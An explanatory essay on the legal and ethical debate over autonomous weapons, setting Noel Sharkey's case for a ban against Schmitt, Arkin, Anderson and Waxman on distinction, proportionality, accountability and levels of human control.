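# Noel Sharkey's replies to military and legal defenders of autonomous weapons

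## Noel Sharkey, his opponents and the case for existing law

Noel Sharkey is a British roboticist who has argued since 2007 that states should not let machines select and attack people. His opponents, mostly lawyers, argue that international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, already restricts such machines well enough. Some add that using the machines could save civilians whom human soldiers would have killed.

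An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense adopted a nearly identical definition in November 2012, and the lawyers work from it. The Predator drone falls outside it because a human operator decides when the drone fires. An autonomous weapon does not need to think or want anything. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, also published in November 2012, quotes Sharkey's distinction between automatic and autonomous robots. In his account, an automatic robot, such as an arm that paints cars, repeats a fixed sequence in orderly surroundings. An autonomous robot also follows a program, but it works in open surroundings and adjusts its movements to what its sensors detect.

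### What Sharkey asks for

In 2012 Sharkey was professor of artificial intelligence and robotics, and of public engagement, at the University of Sheffield, and held a fellowship to assess battlefield robots ethically and technically. US forces had spent a decade publishing plans for robots that would find and destroy targets without human intervention. Sharkey, who came to the subject from engineering, thought that military researchers, journalists and some lawyers credited those robots with abilities that nobody had built. In 2009 he co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which he chairs and which is separate from the Red Cross committee, the ICRC. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020) describe him as one of the two chief figures in the early debate and as central to the work that led to the Campaign to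 Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations formed in 2012.

Sharkey's demand is narrower than the campaign's name suggests. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) calls for a prohibition of "autonomous lethal targeting by free-ranging robots". He wants people to keep direct control of lethal force, so a robot that defuses bombs, or an armed drone whose operator picks the target and fires, would remain legal, although he worries about the spread of armed drones for other reasons. The phrase "free-ranging" also seems to allow fixed defensive guns that shoot down incoming missiles, though he does not make that distinction in the article. The ban he wants is still broad, since it would apply worldwide and cover developing autonomous lethal targeting as well as using it.

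Sharkey argues that robots cannot tell combatants from civilians as the law demands, that they cannot weigh civilian deaths against military gain, and that it would be hard to decide who should answer when they kill unlawfully. He later worked out a five-level scale of human control, from a person who selects and attacks the target to a program that does both. Amoroso and Tamburrini reproduce the scale with small changes.

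### The opponents and the order of events

Michael Schmitt chaired the International Law Department at the US Naval War College, where Jeffrey Thurnher, an army lieutenant colonel, also taught. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, American specialists in national security law, argued against a ban in their December 2012 essay "Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers". Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, believes robots could one day behave better in battle than soldiers.

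Sharkey argues with Anderson, Waxman and Arkin by name, but his connection to Schmitt is indirect, through Human Rights Watch. Sharkey's article is dated Summer 2012, but it mentions a Pentagon announcement of 5 September, so he was still working on it that month. He quotes Anderson and Waxman's essay from a version still in press. On 6 September Human Rights Watch interviewed him by telephone for *Losing Humanity*, which it published in November with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The report draws on him repeatedly and credits him with a technical review.

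*Losing Humanity* took the argument for a ban beyond specialists to a much wider public. In it, Human Rights Watch concluded that fully autonomous weapons could not obey the central rules of IHL, and called for a treaty against developing, producing or using them. In one example, two children play with toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. A human soldier could recognise the mother's fear and the children's game, but a machine might register one person running towards it and two armed individuals. The report cites Sharkey for the general point that people understand one another through subtle cues which machines miss.

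*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Schmitt, 2013) answered the report in February 2013 without mentioning Sharkey. A fuller version, *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), followed in May and cites him in three footnotes. One presents him as an opponent with a "more pessimistic view" of what the machines' sensors can do. In another, Schmitt and Thurnher quote his warning that armed robots will speed up battle until human control becomes a military disadvantage, and use it to support their own case that armies will want autonomy. No known text by Sharkey answers Schmitt by name.

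### The rules both sides appeal to

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds every state.

Distinction is the rule that attacks may target only combatants and military objects. A patrol may shoot a gunman on the roof but not the family on the floor below. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and when in doubt, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian.

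Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. A pilot may not destroy a crowded apartment block to kill one sentry. Because the rule concerns expected rather than actual harm, an attacker in Schmitt's illustration who reasonably expects five civilian deaths and causes fifteen has not broken it, provided that five was not excessive.

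A further rule requires attackers to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose the target, weapon and method that endanger civilians least for the same military gain. If cutting a power line would disable an enemy headquarters just as effectively as bombing a substation in a residential street, the attacker must cut the line.

An Article 36 review, named after an article of the Protocol, is a state's own legal check of a new weapon. For example, before an army buys a missile that searches for radar signals, its lawyers must ask whether the missile's normal use would break international law.

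### Schmitt's case, step by step

Schmitt opens with an awkward point for Human Rights Watch. If autonomous weapons could not meet the legal standards, customary law would already forbid them, even without a treaty. The argument from existing law therefore depends on showing that every autonomous weapon would fail those standards, which he thinks is plainly false.

He thinks the mistake is to confuse two kinds of illegality. An unlawful weapon is illegal in all circumstances. Biological weapons are the standard example, since an army may not use them even against enemy troops. An unlawful use is an illegal use of a lawful weapon. A soldier who shoots a civilian with a rifle breaks the law, but the rifle is still a lawful weapon.

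General IHL has three tests for an unlawful weapon, and autonomy as such fails none of them. The first prohibits weapons that cause combatants suffering with no military purpose. Autonomy doesn't bear on this test because it concerns how a weapon finds its target, not the injury it causes. The second prohibits weapons whose effects escape control, as those of a contagion do. An autonomous vehicle could carry a contagion, but the contagion would make the weapon illegal. The third requires that an attacker be able to direct the weapon at a specific military objective. The critics' strongest argument relies on this test, since a machine that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer seems impossible to direct in this way.

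Schmitt replies with the example of the Scud, the inaccurate missile that Iraq launched during the Gulf War of 1990–91. Launching it at cities was unlawful because it could not reliably hit the military targets inside them. Yet Iraq could have used it against troops in open desert, and it did hit some very large military installations without seriously endangering civilians. A weapon fails the test only if, given its intended use, an attacker could not use it discriminately in any circumstances. So even an autonomous weapon that cannot recognise civilians at all can be lawful. An army could send it against a tank formation in remote desert, or a navy could launch it from warships on the high seas, far from any shipping route. Using it along a road that carries both military and civilian traffic would be illegal.

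Schmitt does hold that a weapon meant for killing people in cities is unlawful from the start unless it can distinguish civilians from combatants. A weapon that cannot do so must have a limited range or programming that keeps it out of places where civilians live. Schmitt and Thurnher add that it arguably needs a time limit as well, because few areas stay empty of civilians.

Sharkey's own example of the Israeli Harpy fits this analysis rather well. The Harpy circles until it detects a radar signal, checks a database to see whether the radar is friendly, and dives onto it if not. Sharkey objects that it cannot tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school. By Schmitt's reasoning, this limitation makes it unlawful to send a Harpy over a town, but not over an empty sea.

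This is hard to fault as a reading of existing law, and it counts against Sharkey's placing of autonomous robots alongside "other indiscriminate weapons". It is a weaker objection to his actual demand, which is for new law modelled on the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. A mine in an uninhabited desert endangers no civilian either, but more than a hundred states banned all anti-personnel mines because of the harm they do where armies actually lay them. Schmitt needs the rest of his argument to show that a ban would be wrong, and not merely that none exists yet.

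He complains that Human Rights Watch asks more of machines than of people. Enemies have disguised themselves as civilians for centuries, and pilots fire missiles at aircraft they cannot see, yet nobody calls the weapons involved illegal. Human judgement also fails. In 1994 American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* destroyed an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, because they believed it was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. Human Rights Watch cites the same disaster as a reason for caution about automated defences, and notes that the official inquiry also called for an investigation of certain design features of the ship's weapon system.

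Whether this is the right comparison is still disputed. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who defends the comparison, complains that his critics never make clear whether they reject it outright or only expect the machines to do worse. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), written from the critics' side, attributes the disagreement with Heller to different views of the weapons' benefits and dangers, and stresses a shared commitment to restraint in war.

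On proportionality, where a machine looks weakest, Schmitt points to a procedure that armed forces already use, the "collateral damage estimate methodology". It estimates civilian casualties from the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics of the attack, the construction of nearby buildings and the probability that civilians are inside. The higher the estimate, the more senior the officer who must approve the attack. Since the procedure already relies on data and algorithms, Schmitt sees no reason why a machine could not perform it about as reliably.

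The estimate is only half of the comparison, as Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledge. Someone must still judge what the attack is worth, which depends on the situation. Destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops is worth more than destroying one far behind the front. Schmitt and Thurnher do not expect machines to make such judgements robustly on their own any time soon, so they propose that people make them beforehand. A commander could set a maximum number of expected civilian casualties for each type of target, low enough to be safe in most conditions, and the weapon would not fire if the estimate exceeded it. They suggest that one civilian casualty per enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. A commander who thinks a tank is not worth even that at a given stage of the war would not deploy the weapon. More advanced versions might adjust the maximum themselves,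 for instance by raising it when they encounter a concentration of tanks.

They treat doubt in a similar way. Sensor readings would raise or lower the estimated probability that a person is a combatant. For example, a small body suggests a child, while a fired weapon suggests a fighter. The machine would not attack if the probability was below a set threshold. Schmitt admits that building software to measure doubt "will prove highly challenging". But the law requires only that an attacker act reasonably, and he applies the same standard to the machine.

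Probably the most important claim in the longer paper is a reply to the critics' objection that IHL requires subjective judgement and machines have none. Schmitt and Thurnher accept both points for the foreseeable future but deny that they count against autonomous weapons, because people will still make the judgements, only earlier. They will make them when they program the weapon, and again when a commander decides to launch it into a particular place. The weapon only applies the limits it was given, and on this view the same people answer for what it does.

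The authors also acknowledge the weakest point of this defence. Limits set at launch rest on what the commander knew then, including the daily movements of people in the area, which change. The longer a weapon operates after its last human instruction, they write, the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. Amoroso and Tamburrini raise the same difficulty about a later model of the Harpy, which can patrol for several hours while civilians enter the area below. So the legal defence is strongest for a short mission in a confined and empty place. It weakens the further a machine roams and the longer it stays out, which makes the free-ranging robot that Sharkey wants to prohibit the hardest case to defend.

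Schmitt's positive argument against a ban rests on the duty to take precautions. Under that duty, an autonomous weapon is illegal in any situation where a weapon under human control would do the same job with less harm to civilians and without significant extra risk to its operator. Schmitt thinks this should calm most fears. He argues that the same duty would favour an autonomous weapon that had better sensors than any crewed system, or carried non-lethal arms that crewed systems lack. If that weapon were banned, a commander could lawfully use the cruder alternative, so long as the expected harm was proportionate, and more civilians would suffer. The reasoning is valid, but its force depends on such a weapon being built, and he concedes that in 2013 nobody could say with authority that one would be.

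He thought that uncertainty counted against a ban, since nobody could rule out the better weapon either. He argued that fully autonomous weapons had not "left the drawing board" and that states had almost never outlawed a weapon before fielding it. The one modern exception he found was the 1995 ban on permanently blinding lasers. Armies gave up little under that ban because lasers that blind temporarily can generally serve the same purpose. He doubted that any state would seriously consider a ban before it understood what the weapons could do.

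How premature a ban was in 2013 depends partly on definitions. Schmitt classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person has chosen the category of target, so under his definition a missile that hunts for enemy radars need not count as fully autonomous. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, whose classification Amoroso and Tamburrini follow, counts such missiles, robotic sentries and ships' defensive guns as existing autonomous weapons. In 1980 the US Navy installed its first Phalanx gun, which can find, track and fire at incoming missiles without human help.

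## Whether machines can obey the law or reduce civilian harm

Schmitt's defence holds as long as some autonomous weapons are lawful in some places. Ronald Arkin goes further, hoping that machines will one day obey the law better than soldiers do, so that fewer civilians die. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he begins with the record of human armies. Soldiers kill civilians in revenge for dead friends, because their orders were unclear, or because their superiors want a high body count, and some enjoy it. A century and a half of humanitarian law has not stopped them, and Arkin calls being human "the weakest point in the kill chain".

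Some of these causes would not apply to a robot. A soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car speeding towards him because waiting could get him killed. An army can accept the loss of a robot, so its programmers can make it wait until the danger is certain. A robot would feel no rage or panic, and it need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they already believe, as the crew of the *Vincennes* seem to have done. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors than human eyes and to combine more information before firing. They could record what the soldiers beside them do, which might deter crimes.

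Arkin asks only that a robot outperform soldiers, since even an imperfect machine would then save lives. He thinks armies might be morally obliged to use a robot that could do this. His own research, partly funded by the US Army, had produced only a prototype tested in simulation, and he calls the work "baby-steps" towards a robot that follows the law at least as well as soldiers do. He has in mind narrow tasks alongside soldiers in wars between states, not the counterinsurgencies of the time, and he supports a moratorium until the machines meet international standards.

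In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), James Beldon, then a wing commander in the Royal Air Force, wants engineers to design weapons without the human weaknesses that lead soldiers to break the law. He names Sharkey and writes that his objection that machines cannot interpret human intentions and emotions reflects "technology as it is now, not as it might be in the future". In an introduction added in 2022, Beldon cites Russian war crimes in Ukraine as further proof of what people do in war, but admits that artificial intelligence had advanced more slowly than he expected.

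The Russian example fits the argument badly because, by Beldon's own account, people throughout the Russian command structure commissioned those crimes. Replacing a frightened conscript with a machine would not stop a general who wants civilians dead, and an obedient machine would serve that general better. Arkin wants robots that can refuse unlawful orders, but he lists the military's possible reluctance to allow this among the objections to his plan. Arkin's argument is much stronger for crimes that soldiers commit in panic or rage than for crimes committed as a matter of policy.

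Beldon also notes that Arkin's evidence is mostly about people. Nearly two-thirds of an earlier paper by Arkin is about human failings, and Beldon calls the machines' virtues "as yet unproven". Sharkey raises a similar objection. He accepts that soldiers sometimes behave unethically, but denies that this means robots would behave better. He would rather spend the money on finding out where soldiers' moral reasoning fails, and on better training and supervision.

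### What Sharkey thought robots lacked

In 2012 Sharkey named three things that robots lacked and would need to distinguish civilians from combatants. The first was adequate sensing. He wrote that cameras, lasers and infrared sensors might establish that something was a human, but not much else. Laboratory systems could recognise still faces, but he doubted that they would cope with moving people or views from the air. British teenagers were already defeating surveillance cameras by wearing hoods.

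Robots also lacked a usable definition of a civilian. According to Sharkey, a computer can carry out any procedure that someone can write down in full, like a recipe or a knitting pattern. Nobody can write such a procedure for recognising civilians. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense to identify them, and Additional Protocol I says in effect that a civilian is anyone who is not a combatant. A programmer who uses that rule must still specify how to recognise a combatant, who may be wearing ordinary clothes.

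The last missing component was common sense about the battlefield. The philosopher Robert Sparrow gives examples in *Robots and Respect* (2016). In many places men carry rifles as a matter of honour, and children climb on old tanks in playgrounds. A machine could correctly identify the rifle or the tank and still attack the wrong people, just as the Harpy can identify a radar but fail to detect the school beneath it. Sharkey calls the Harpy's ability a "weak form of discrimination". He guessed that within fifty years robots might be able to discriminate between people to a limited extent, in narrow conditions. He suspected that no computer would ever match human judgement at this task, though he allowed in a footnote that an unforeseen event might change his mind.

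Sharkey distinguishes an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing and aiming the munition that does the least harm. US forces already had software for this, nicknamed "bugsplat". Sharkey imagines a strike near a school with 200 children in it, where the software might help the attackers choose a bomb that kills fifty of them instead of all 200. The hard problem is deciding whether to strike at all. Whether fifty deaths are excessive depends on what the attack would gain, and the software does not assess that. Sharkey thinks an experienced commander must make the decision and be accountable for it.

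In 2013, neither Sharkey nor Schmitt and Thurnher proposed that a machine should decide how many children's lives a military gain is worth. Schmitt and Thurnher wanted commanders to set casualty limits before launch, and the two sides disagreed about whether a person could make that decision in advance.

### Arkin's software and the word "guilt"

Arkin's main proposal is an "ethical governor", software that checks an intended attack against coded rules and blocks it if it breaks one. Anderson and Waxman, arguing against a ban, wrote that leading roboticists were working on algorithms for distinction and proportionality, and gave Arkin's work as their example. Sharkey objects that they cite only one roboticist, and that Arkin was not researching either problem. Arkin's software would get its facts from other systems, which nobody had yet built. For example, a rule might forbid firing when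 more than two civilians are near the target. The software could easily apply this rule if given the number, but it has no camera and no means of counting civilians or telling "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank.

Arkin's own essay supports Sharkey. It lists telling targets apart and recognising people who are out of the fight among the "profound technological challenges" that remain. Anderson and Waxman had presented these problems as work in progress, but Arkin assumed that others would solve them.

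Sparrow also doubts the governor because it treats ethics as a set of clear rules with a clear order of priority, which philosophers have never produced. Arkin suggests that a human operator could watch the robot's reasoning and step in. Sparrow replies that this gives up much of what armies want from autonomy, namely faster decisions and freedom from radio links that an enemy can jam.

Arkin also gave his design a variable called guilt. In *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013), Sharkey and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman set out the rule:

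IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_l-ethical = 0

V_guilt is a single number that rises whenever the system registers an ethical violation. Once it passes a fixed limit, Max_guilt, the robot is no longer allowed to fire.

In an invented example, suppose the limit is 10 and the starting value is 0. A strike kills a civilian unlawfully, an operator reports it, and the number rises by 4. A second reported violation adds 3, making 7. A third adds 5, making 12, and the robot stops firing. If nobody reports the second violation, the total after the third is only 9, and the robot keeps firing. The robot depends on people to report its violations, and even when they report every one, in this example it stops only after three unlawful strikes.

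Sharkey compares the variable to a thermostat, which cuts off the heat at a set temperature. He imagines a care home owner who saves money by turning down the heating until elderly residents fall ill from the cold. A court forces him to install a thermostat fixed at a safe level. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical, because people made the moral decision and the device only carries it out. By the same reasoning, a robot that stops firing when the variable reaches 12 feels no guilt. Sharkey and Suchman suggest calling the variable a "weapons disabler".

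The phrase "wishful mnemonic" comes from Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale. He warned that a programmer who names a routine "UNDERSTAND" may come to believe that it understands, and suggested calling it "G0034" to see whether anyone was still convinced. Sharkey worries that a legislator who hears that robots can feel guilt and compassion may think the moral problem has been solved.

Sharkey is right about the word, but a thermostat can keep residents warm without feeling anything, and a weapons disabler could likewise protect civilians if the reports reaching it were accurate and prompt. His criticism removes a misleading reason to trust Arkin's robots, but it doesn't settle whether they would kill fewer people.

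### The debate in Geneva

Arkin's essay appeared in the next issue of the journal that had published Sharkey and Suchman's. He argued that saying engineers cannot build a law-abiding robot does not make it true, and that the same reasoning would have ruled out supersonic aircraft and self-driving cars. He saw "no fundamental scientific barriers" to building such a robot, but he did not defend the guilt variable. He also dismissed some of the case for a ban as fear inspired by Hollywood, which is unfair to Sharkey, who spends much of his 2012 article attacking science-fiction ideas about robots.

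Sharkey and Arkin debated in Geneva on 13 May 2014, during states' first talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The fullest account comes from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014), which was on Sharkey's side. Arkin told the delegates that the weapons could save civilian lives "if properly developed and deployed", that nobody should deploy them until they could comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), and that a ban was premature. Sharkey called Arkin's hopes a "dream". He replied that decades of research had produced no reliable way to distinguish civilians from combatants, and that there was no quantitative way to balance military advantage against civilian lives. He added that nobody could predict how such a weapon would behave against an enemy who kept adapting to it.

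When the chair invited questions, Jody Williams, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, asked Arkin when the arms industry had ever created a weapon specifically to reduce civilian casualties. Her question about motive is fair, because Arkin had shown at most that a robot designed for that purpose might be possible. An army that wanted faster or cheaper killing could build autonomous weapons without the restraint.

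Arkin and Sharkey disagreed less in practice than the staging of their debate suggested. Both opposed deploying the machines as they then were. Arkin wanted to wait and keep researching, while Sharkey thought waiting would let the weapons come into use whether or not they could obey the law.

### Deserts, seas and cities

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014) prints papers by both roboticists from a Red Cross meeting that March, two months before the debate. In his paper, Sharkey concedes that automatic target recognition works in uncluttered surroundings on military objects "such as tanks in the desert and ships at sea". Schmitt had used almost the same examples to argue that even a weapon unable to recognise civilians could be lawful.

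Sharkey and Brehm (2014) explain in *Losing control of our humanity* that software able to recognise a tank's shape on a sandy plain struggled to tell a tank from a truck among trees. A heat sensor could easily confuse a tank with a school bus. They add that better target recognition would still not establish that an attack was lawful.

Sparrow supports a ban but thinks critics have underrated the case for restricted uses. Few civilians travel by submarine, and military aircraft, artillery and air defences are fairly easy to tell from civilian objects. He says existing systems already distinguish these three reliably. He concludes that autonomous weapons are not inherently indiscriminate, which contradicts Sharkey's 2012 description of them and supports Schmitt's.

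Yet even on the open sea, a weapon could struggle to identify lawful targets. Sparrow describes a warship holed below the waterline, with every sailor working to keep it afloat. It poses no threat, but on radar it may look just like a ship that is still fighting. Schmitt's example has no civilians in it, but the law also protects enemies who can no longer fight. It is also hard to restrict a weapon to the desert once an army owns it. An enemy who knows that it works only on open ground will park his tanks among the trees, and commanders will then want to send it there.

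In his 2014 paper, Sharkey also states an exception that he only hinted at in his 2012 article. He writes that fixed defensive guns "may be acceptable" under constant human watch, and he does not count them as fully autonomous. However, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes as predominant a definition of autonomous weapons that includes ordinary systems armies have had for decades.

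Sparrow also questions Arkin's standard. Suppose soldiers typically kill three civilians for every ten combatants. A soldier who negligently killed two could not excuse himself by pointing to the average. Sparrow argues that the proper standard is no such killings at all, even if people seldom meet it. This is persuasive as a rule for judging a soldier, but less so for choosing between two lawful ways of fighting, where the choice could decide whether a third civilian dies. Sparrow's own case for a ban rests instead on the view that sending a machine to kill people disrespects their humanity.

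In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Kevin Jon Heller defends comparing autonomous weapons with human soldiers in each situation. He argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon only where the weapon would comply with IHL at least as well as human soldiers would, and that the state must show this. He expects machines to meet this standard soon in some air and sea combat, but perhaps never in dense cities. He also thinks critics exaggerate how much judgement the law requires, because many of its rules depend on things an observer can see, such as a uniform, a tank or raised hands. He grants that children playing with toy guns are a case that needs human judgement.

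In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, both members of Sharkey's committee, ICRAC, had criticised an earlier article by Heller. They checked his evidence that machines see well and found that one figure, "nearly 95%" certainty in spotting weapons, came from a company's promotional video for a scanner meant for shopping malls and hotels. They call the belief that autonomous weapons will morally outperform people "an article of faith".

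The setting matters even if the figure is true. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time about both armed and unarmed people, and it scans a market where 20 out of 1,000 people are armed. It would flag 19 armed people and 49 unarmed people, so most of the people it flagged would be unarmed. Among 1,000 soldiers in a desert, the same detector would rarely flag an unarmed person, because nearly everyone there would be armed.

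Heller replies that soldiers make mistakes too, and that engineers can improve a machine more easily than an army can improve how soldiers perform under fire. He accepts that companies' claims need scepticism. He also accepts that another critic, Marta Bo, has a legitimate concern that a fair comparison is difficult without good statistics on human targeting errors. Comparing machines with soldiers is a sensible standard, but a state would struggle to show that its weapons met it.

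### What has changed since 2014

Sharkey's 2014 statement that nobody had yet fielded an autonomous combat platform is out of date. According to *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), an AFP report published by Gulf News, Russia has used autonomous weapons in Ukraine and the United States has used them in Iran, though they are not yet widespread. Sharkey had also doubted that machines could recognise moving people from the air. Heller cites a demonstration in which a Ukrainian quadcopter locked onto a man and then flew itself, following him by camera. This does not fully resolve Sharkey's doubt, because following a chosen man is easier than working out whether he is a lawful target.

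Most machine targeting in recent wars has not been fully autonomous, because people approve the targets that software proposes. An analyst quoted by Gulf News said US forces struck as many as 1,000 targets a day in the war with Iran. Schwarz and Renic cite a report that operators of Project Maven, an American targeting system, could approve 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. These figures do not show how many of the targets were lawful, so they cannot settle whether Arkin or Sharkey was right about civilian harm.

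Progress in AI has weakened Sharkey's account of what computers cannot do. He argued that someone would have to write down a definition of a civilian, but modern systems learn categories from examples. His 2014 paper listed perceiving patterns, reasoning inductively and deliberating as human strengths. AI models now do all three, often very well, and they answer everyday common-sense questions that no program of 2012 could handle. His suspicion that such reasoning might be beyond computers looks wrong, and Arkin's view that there was no fundamental barrier to it looks much more plausible.

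The main difficulties now are data and reliability. Someone must label the training examples, and the label "combatant" is only as accurate as the labeller's knowledge of who was fighting. Schwarz and Renic cite research showing that violent acts vary greatly from one person to another and can closely resemble harmless ones. In 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said that the most advanced systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Whether they will become reliable enough is an empirical question that cannot be answered from Sharkey's 2012 arguments.

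Two of Sharkey's points do not depend on the state of technology. One is his warning that words can mislead people about what a machine will do. A present-day model can write a moving apology for a bad strike, but a legislator can no more judge from that apology whether the next strike will be lawful than from the name of Arkin's variable. The other is the hard proportionality problem. The law has no formula for weighing the destruction of a tank against the death of a child, and two experienced commanders can judge the same attack differently without either breaking the law. Engineers can test whether a machine recognises a tank because there is a right answer to compare its output with, but they have no such answer for whether destroying the tank justified the child's death.

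## Who answers for an unlawful attack, and what human control requires

A court can ask a commander why he thought destroying a tank was worth a child's life, and punish him if his answer reveals a crime, but it can't question or punish a machine. Critics of autonomous weapons therefore fear an accountability gap, where an unlawful killing occurs and no person can fairly be held responsible. Some defenders reply that saving lives matters more than closing this gap, and others reply that the gap hardly exists.

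### The defenders' case

The first reply comes from Anderson and Waxman, who call after-the-fact trials "just one of many mechanisms" for making armies obey the laws of war, in a passage that Sharkey quotes. They argue that if states insist on individual criminal liability, they risk blocking machines that "would, if successful, reduce actual harms to civilians". Suppose a new weapon would halve civilian deaths but make the remaining ones harder to prosecute. On this reasoning, a state that rejected the weapon for that reason would let more civilians die so that it could hold trials.

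Schmitt gives the second reply, answering Human Rights Watch's conclusion that there was no fair and effective way to assign responsibility for what autonomous weapons do. He argues that people can be responsible for an attack they did not control when it happened. Someone has to program the weapon, and anyone who programs it to commit war crimes is accountable for them. He thinks misuse is much more likely than deliberate programming of this kind. An operator who sends a weapon that cannot recognise civilians into an area where civilians and fighters mix has committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack, and so has the commander who ordered it. A commander is also guilty if they knew of the plan and failed to stop it, or if they learned of the attack later and did nothing to hold those responsible to account.

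In all of Schmitt's examples, somebody did wrong or neglected a duty. Cases in which everyone seems to have behaved reasonably are harder. The ICRC, summarising its 2014 expert meeting, noted that autonomous weapons may be so unpredictable that programmers and commanders lack the knowledge or intent needed for a war crimes conviction.

### Sharkey's reply and a mistaken strike

Sharkey holds that a robot cannot be accountable because it has no agency. He thinks it would be unfair to blame the commander who sent it, because the fault might lie with the person who programmed the mission, the manufacturer, or the senior staff and policymakers who decided to deploy the robot. Someone could also claim that the robot was damaged or that an enemy had tampered with it.

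Sharkey replies briefly to Anderson and Waxman with a moral claim and a practical one. He argues that using a weapon without a clear chain of accountability is "not a moral option", and that many more civilians could be in danger if accountability does not enforce compliance with the law.

An invented case helps to test both. A commander sends an autonomous weapon over a valley for three hours to destroy rocket launchers mounted on trucks. Drone pictures from that morning show no civilians. In the second hour, a farmer drives in with irrigation pipes on his truck. The weapon mistakes the pipes for rockets and kills him and his two sons.

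Everyone involved has an excuse, though some of the excuses might fail in court. The commander checked the valley and had no reason to expect the farmer. Schmitt's answer would have worked well if the commander had known that farmers used the road. The programmer tested the software on launchers and ordinary trucks but never thought of pipes. The manufacturer told the army how often the weapon made mistakes, and the army bought it anyway. The policymakers approved it only for places without civilians, and the valley appeared to be one. An enemy may have tampered with the weapon, which Schmitt accepts as a real risk, but the explosion destroyed most of the evidence.

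Schmitt could reply that if everyone acted reasonably, the strike was a tragic mistake, not a crime. The law would treat a pilot's honest mistake the same way. But an investigator could ask the pilot what he saw and decide whether a careful pilot would have waited. Nobody looked at the farmer's truck before the machine fired, so there is no human judgement about it to examine.

A government could make the chain of accountability clear by declaring the commander answerable for everything the weapon does. But he would then take the blame for a mistake about pipes he never saw, which is the unfairness Sharkey objects to. So the moral claim requires that the person held accountable was in a position to prevent the mistake.

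The practical claim depends on how commanders behave. A commander who expects to answer for the farmer's death has a reason to shorten the mission or send another drone to look first. If soldiers would kill ten civilians in a month of such missions and the weapon would kill four, Anderson and Waxman's reasoning favours the weapon. But the weapon would kill twelve if commanders who did not fear prosecution launched three times as many missions. Sharkey offers no evidence that they would, and Anderson and Waxman's case also rests on a condition, "if successful".

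Armies also face pressures other than prosecution. The ICRC lists state responsibility, product liability and corporate criminal liability as other routes to accountability, and a state can be responsible for a violation even when no court can convict an individual. These routes weaken the practical claim more than the moral one, which would stand even if the weapon saved lives.

### Five levels of control

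Sharkey proposes keeping a person in a position to prevent the mistake. He adapted a scale from research on human supervisory control, in which a person directs or monitors a computer program that controls a machine. In *Staying in the loop* (2016), he says that classifying weapons on this scale makes it easier to see who is responsible. He published verdicts on the scale's levels in February 2014 with Brehm, in March 2014 for the ICRC meeting, and in 2018 in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*.

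| Level | Who does what | February 2014 | March 2014 | 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Acceptable under strict conditions | Acceptable | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses | Might be acceptable | Acceptable | Could be acceptable |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve | Unacceptable | Could be acceptable | Unacceptable |
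| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks without a person | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

At Level 1, an officer would study the farmer's truck himself. Sharkey requires the officer to know what is happening in the target area at the time of the attack, be able to notice any changes since he planned it, and have time to consider whether the attack is necessary and whom else it might hurt. He must also be able to call it off quickly.

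At Level 2, the program might show the officer six trucks. Sharkey accepts this only if the officer deliberates about each one, including whether any of them is a lawful target. In 2018 he also warned about ranked lists, because a hurried or distracted officer will tend to choose the truck at the top.

At Level 3, the program picks the farmer's truck and waits for the officer to approve. At Level 4, it picks the truck and fires unless he objects in time. The two look similar on a screen, but if the officer is unsure and does nothing, the farmer lives at Level 3 and dies at Level 4.

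Sharkey and Brehm argue that a Level 4 weapon, which attacks unless someone intervenes, undermines IHL's presumption that a person of uncertain status is a civilian, because it treats the operator's silence as permission to kill. Schmitt and Thurnher's proposed doubt threshold partly answers this objection, since the software could refuse to select anyone whose status was too uncertain. But the veto exists to catch the software's mistakes, and an operator who suspects one still has to act before the time to veto runs out.

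Level 5 covers the autonomous weapons that Sharkey wants to ban. The weapon over the valley is at this level because nobody had a chance to approve or veto its attack on the truck.

### Why approval may not be enough

Level 3 is harder to condemn because the weapon fires only if a person approves. Sharkey objects that operators are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion and not look for evidence against it.

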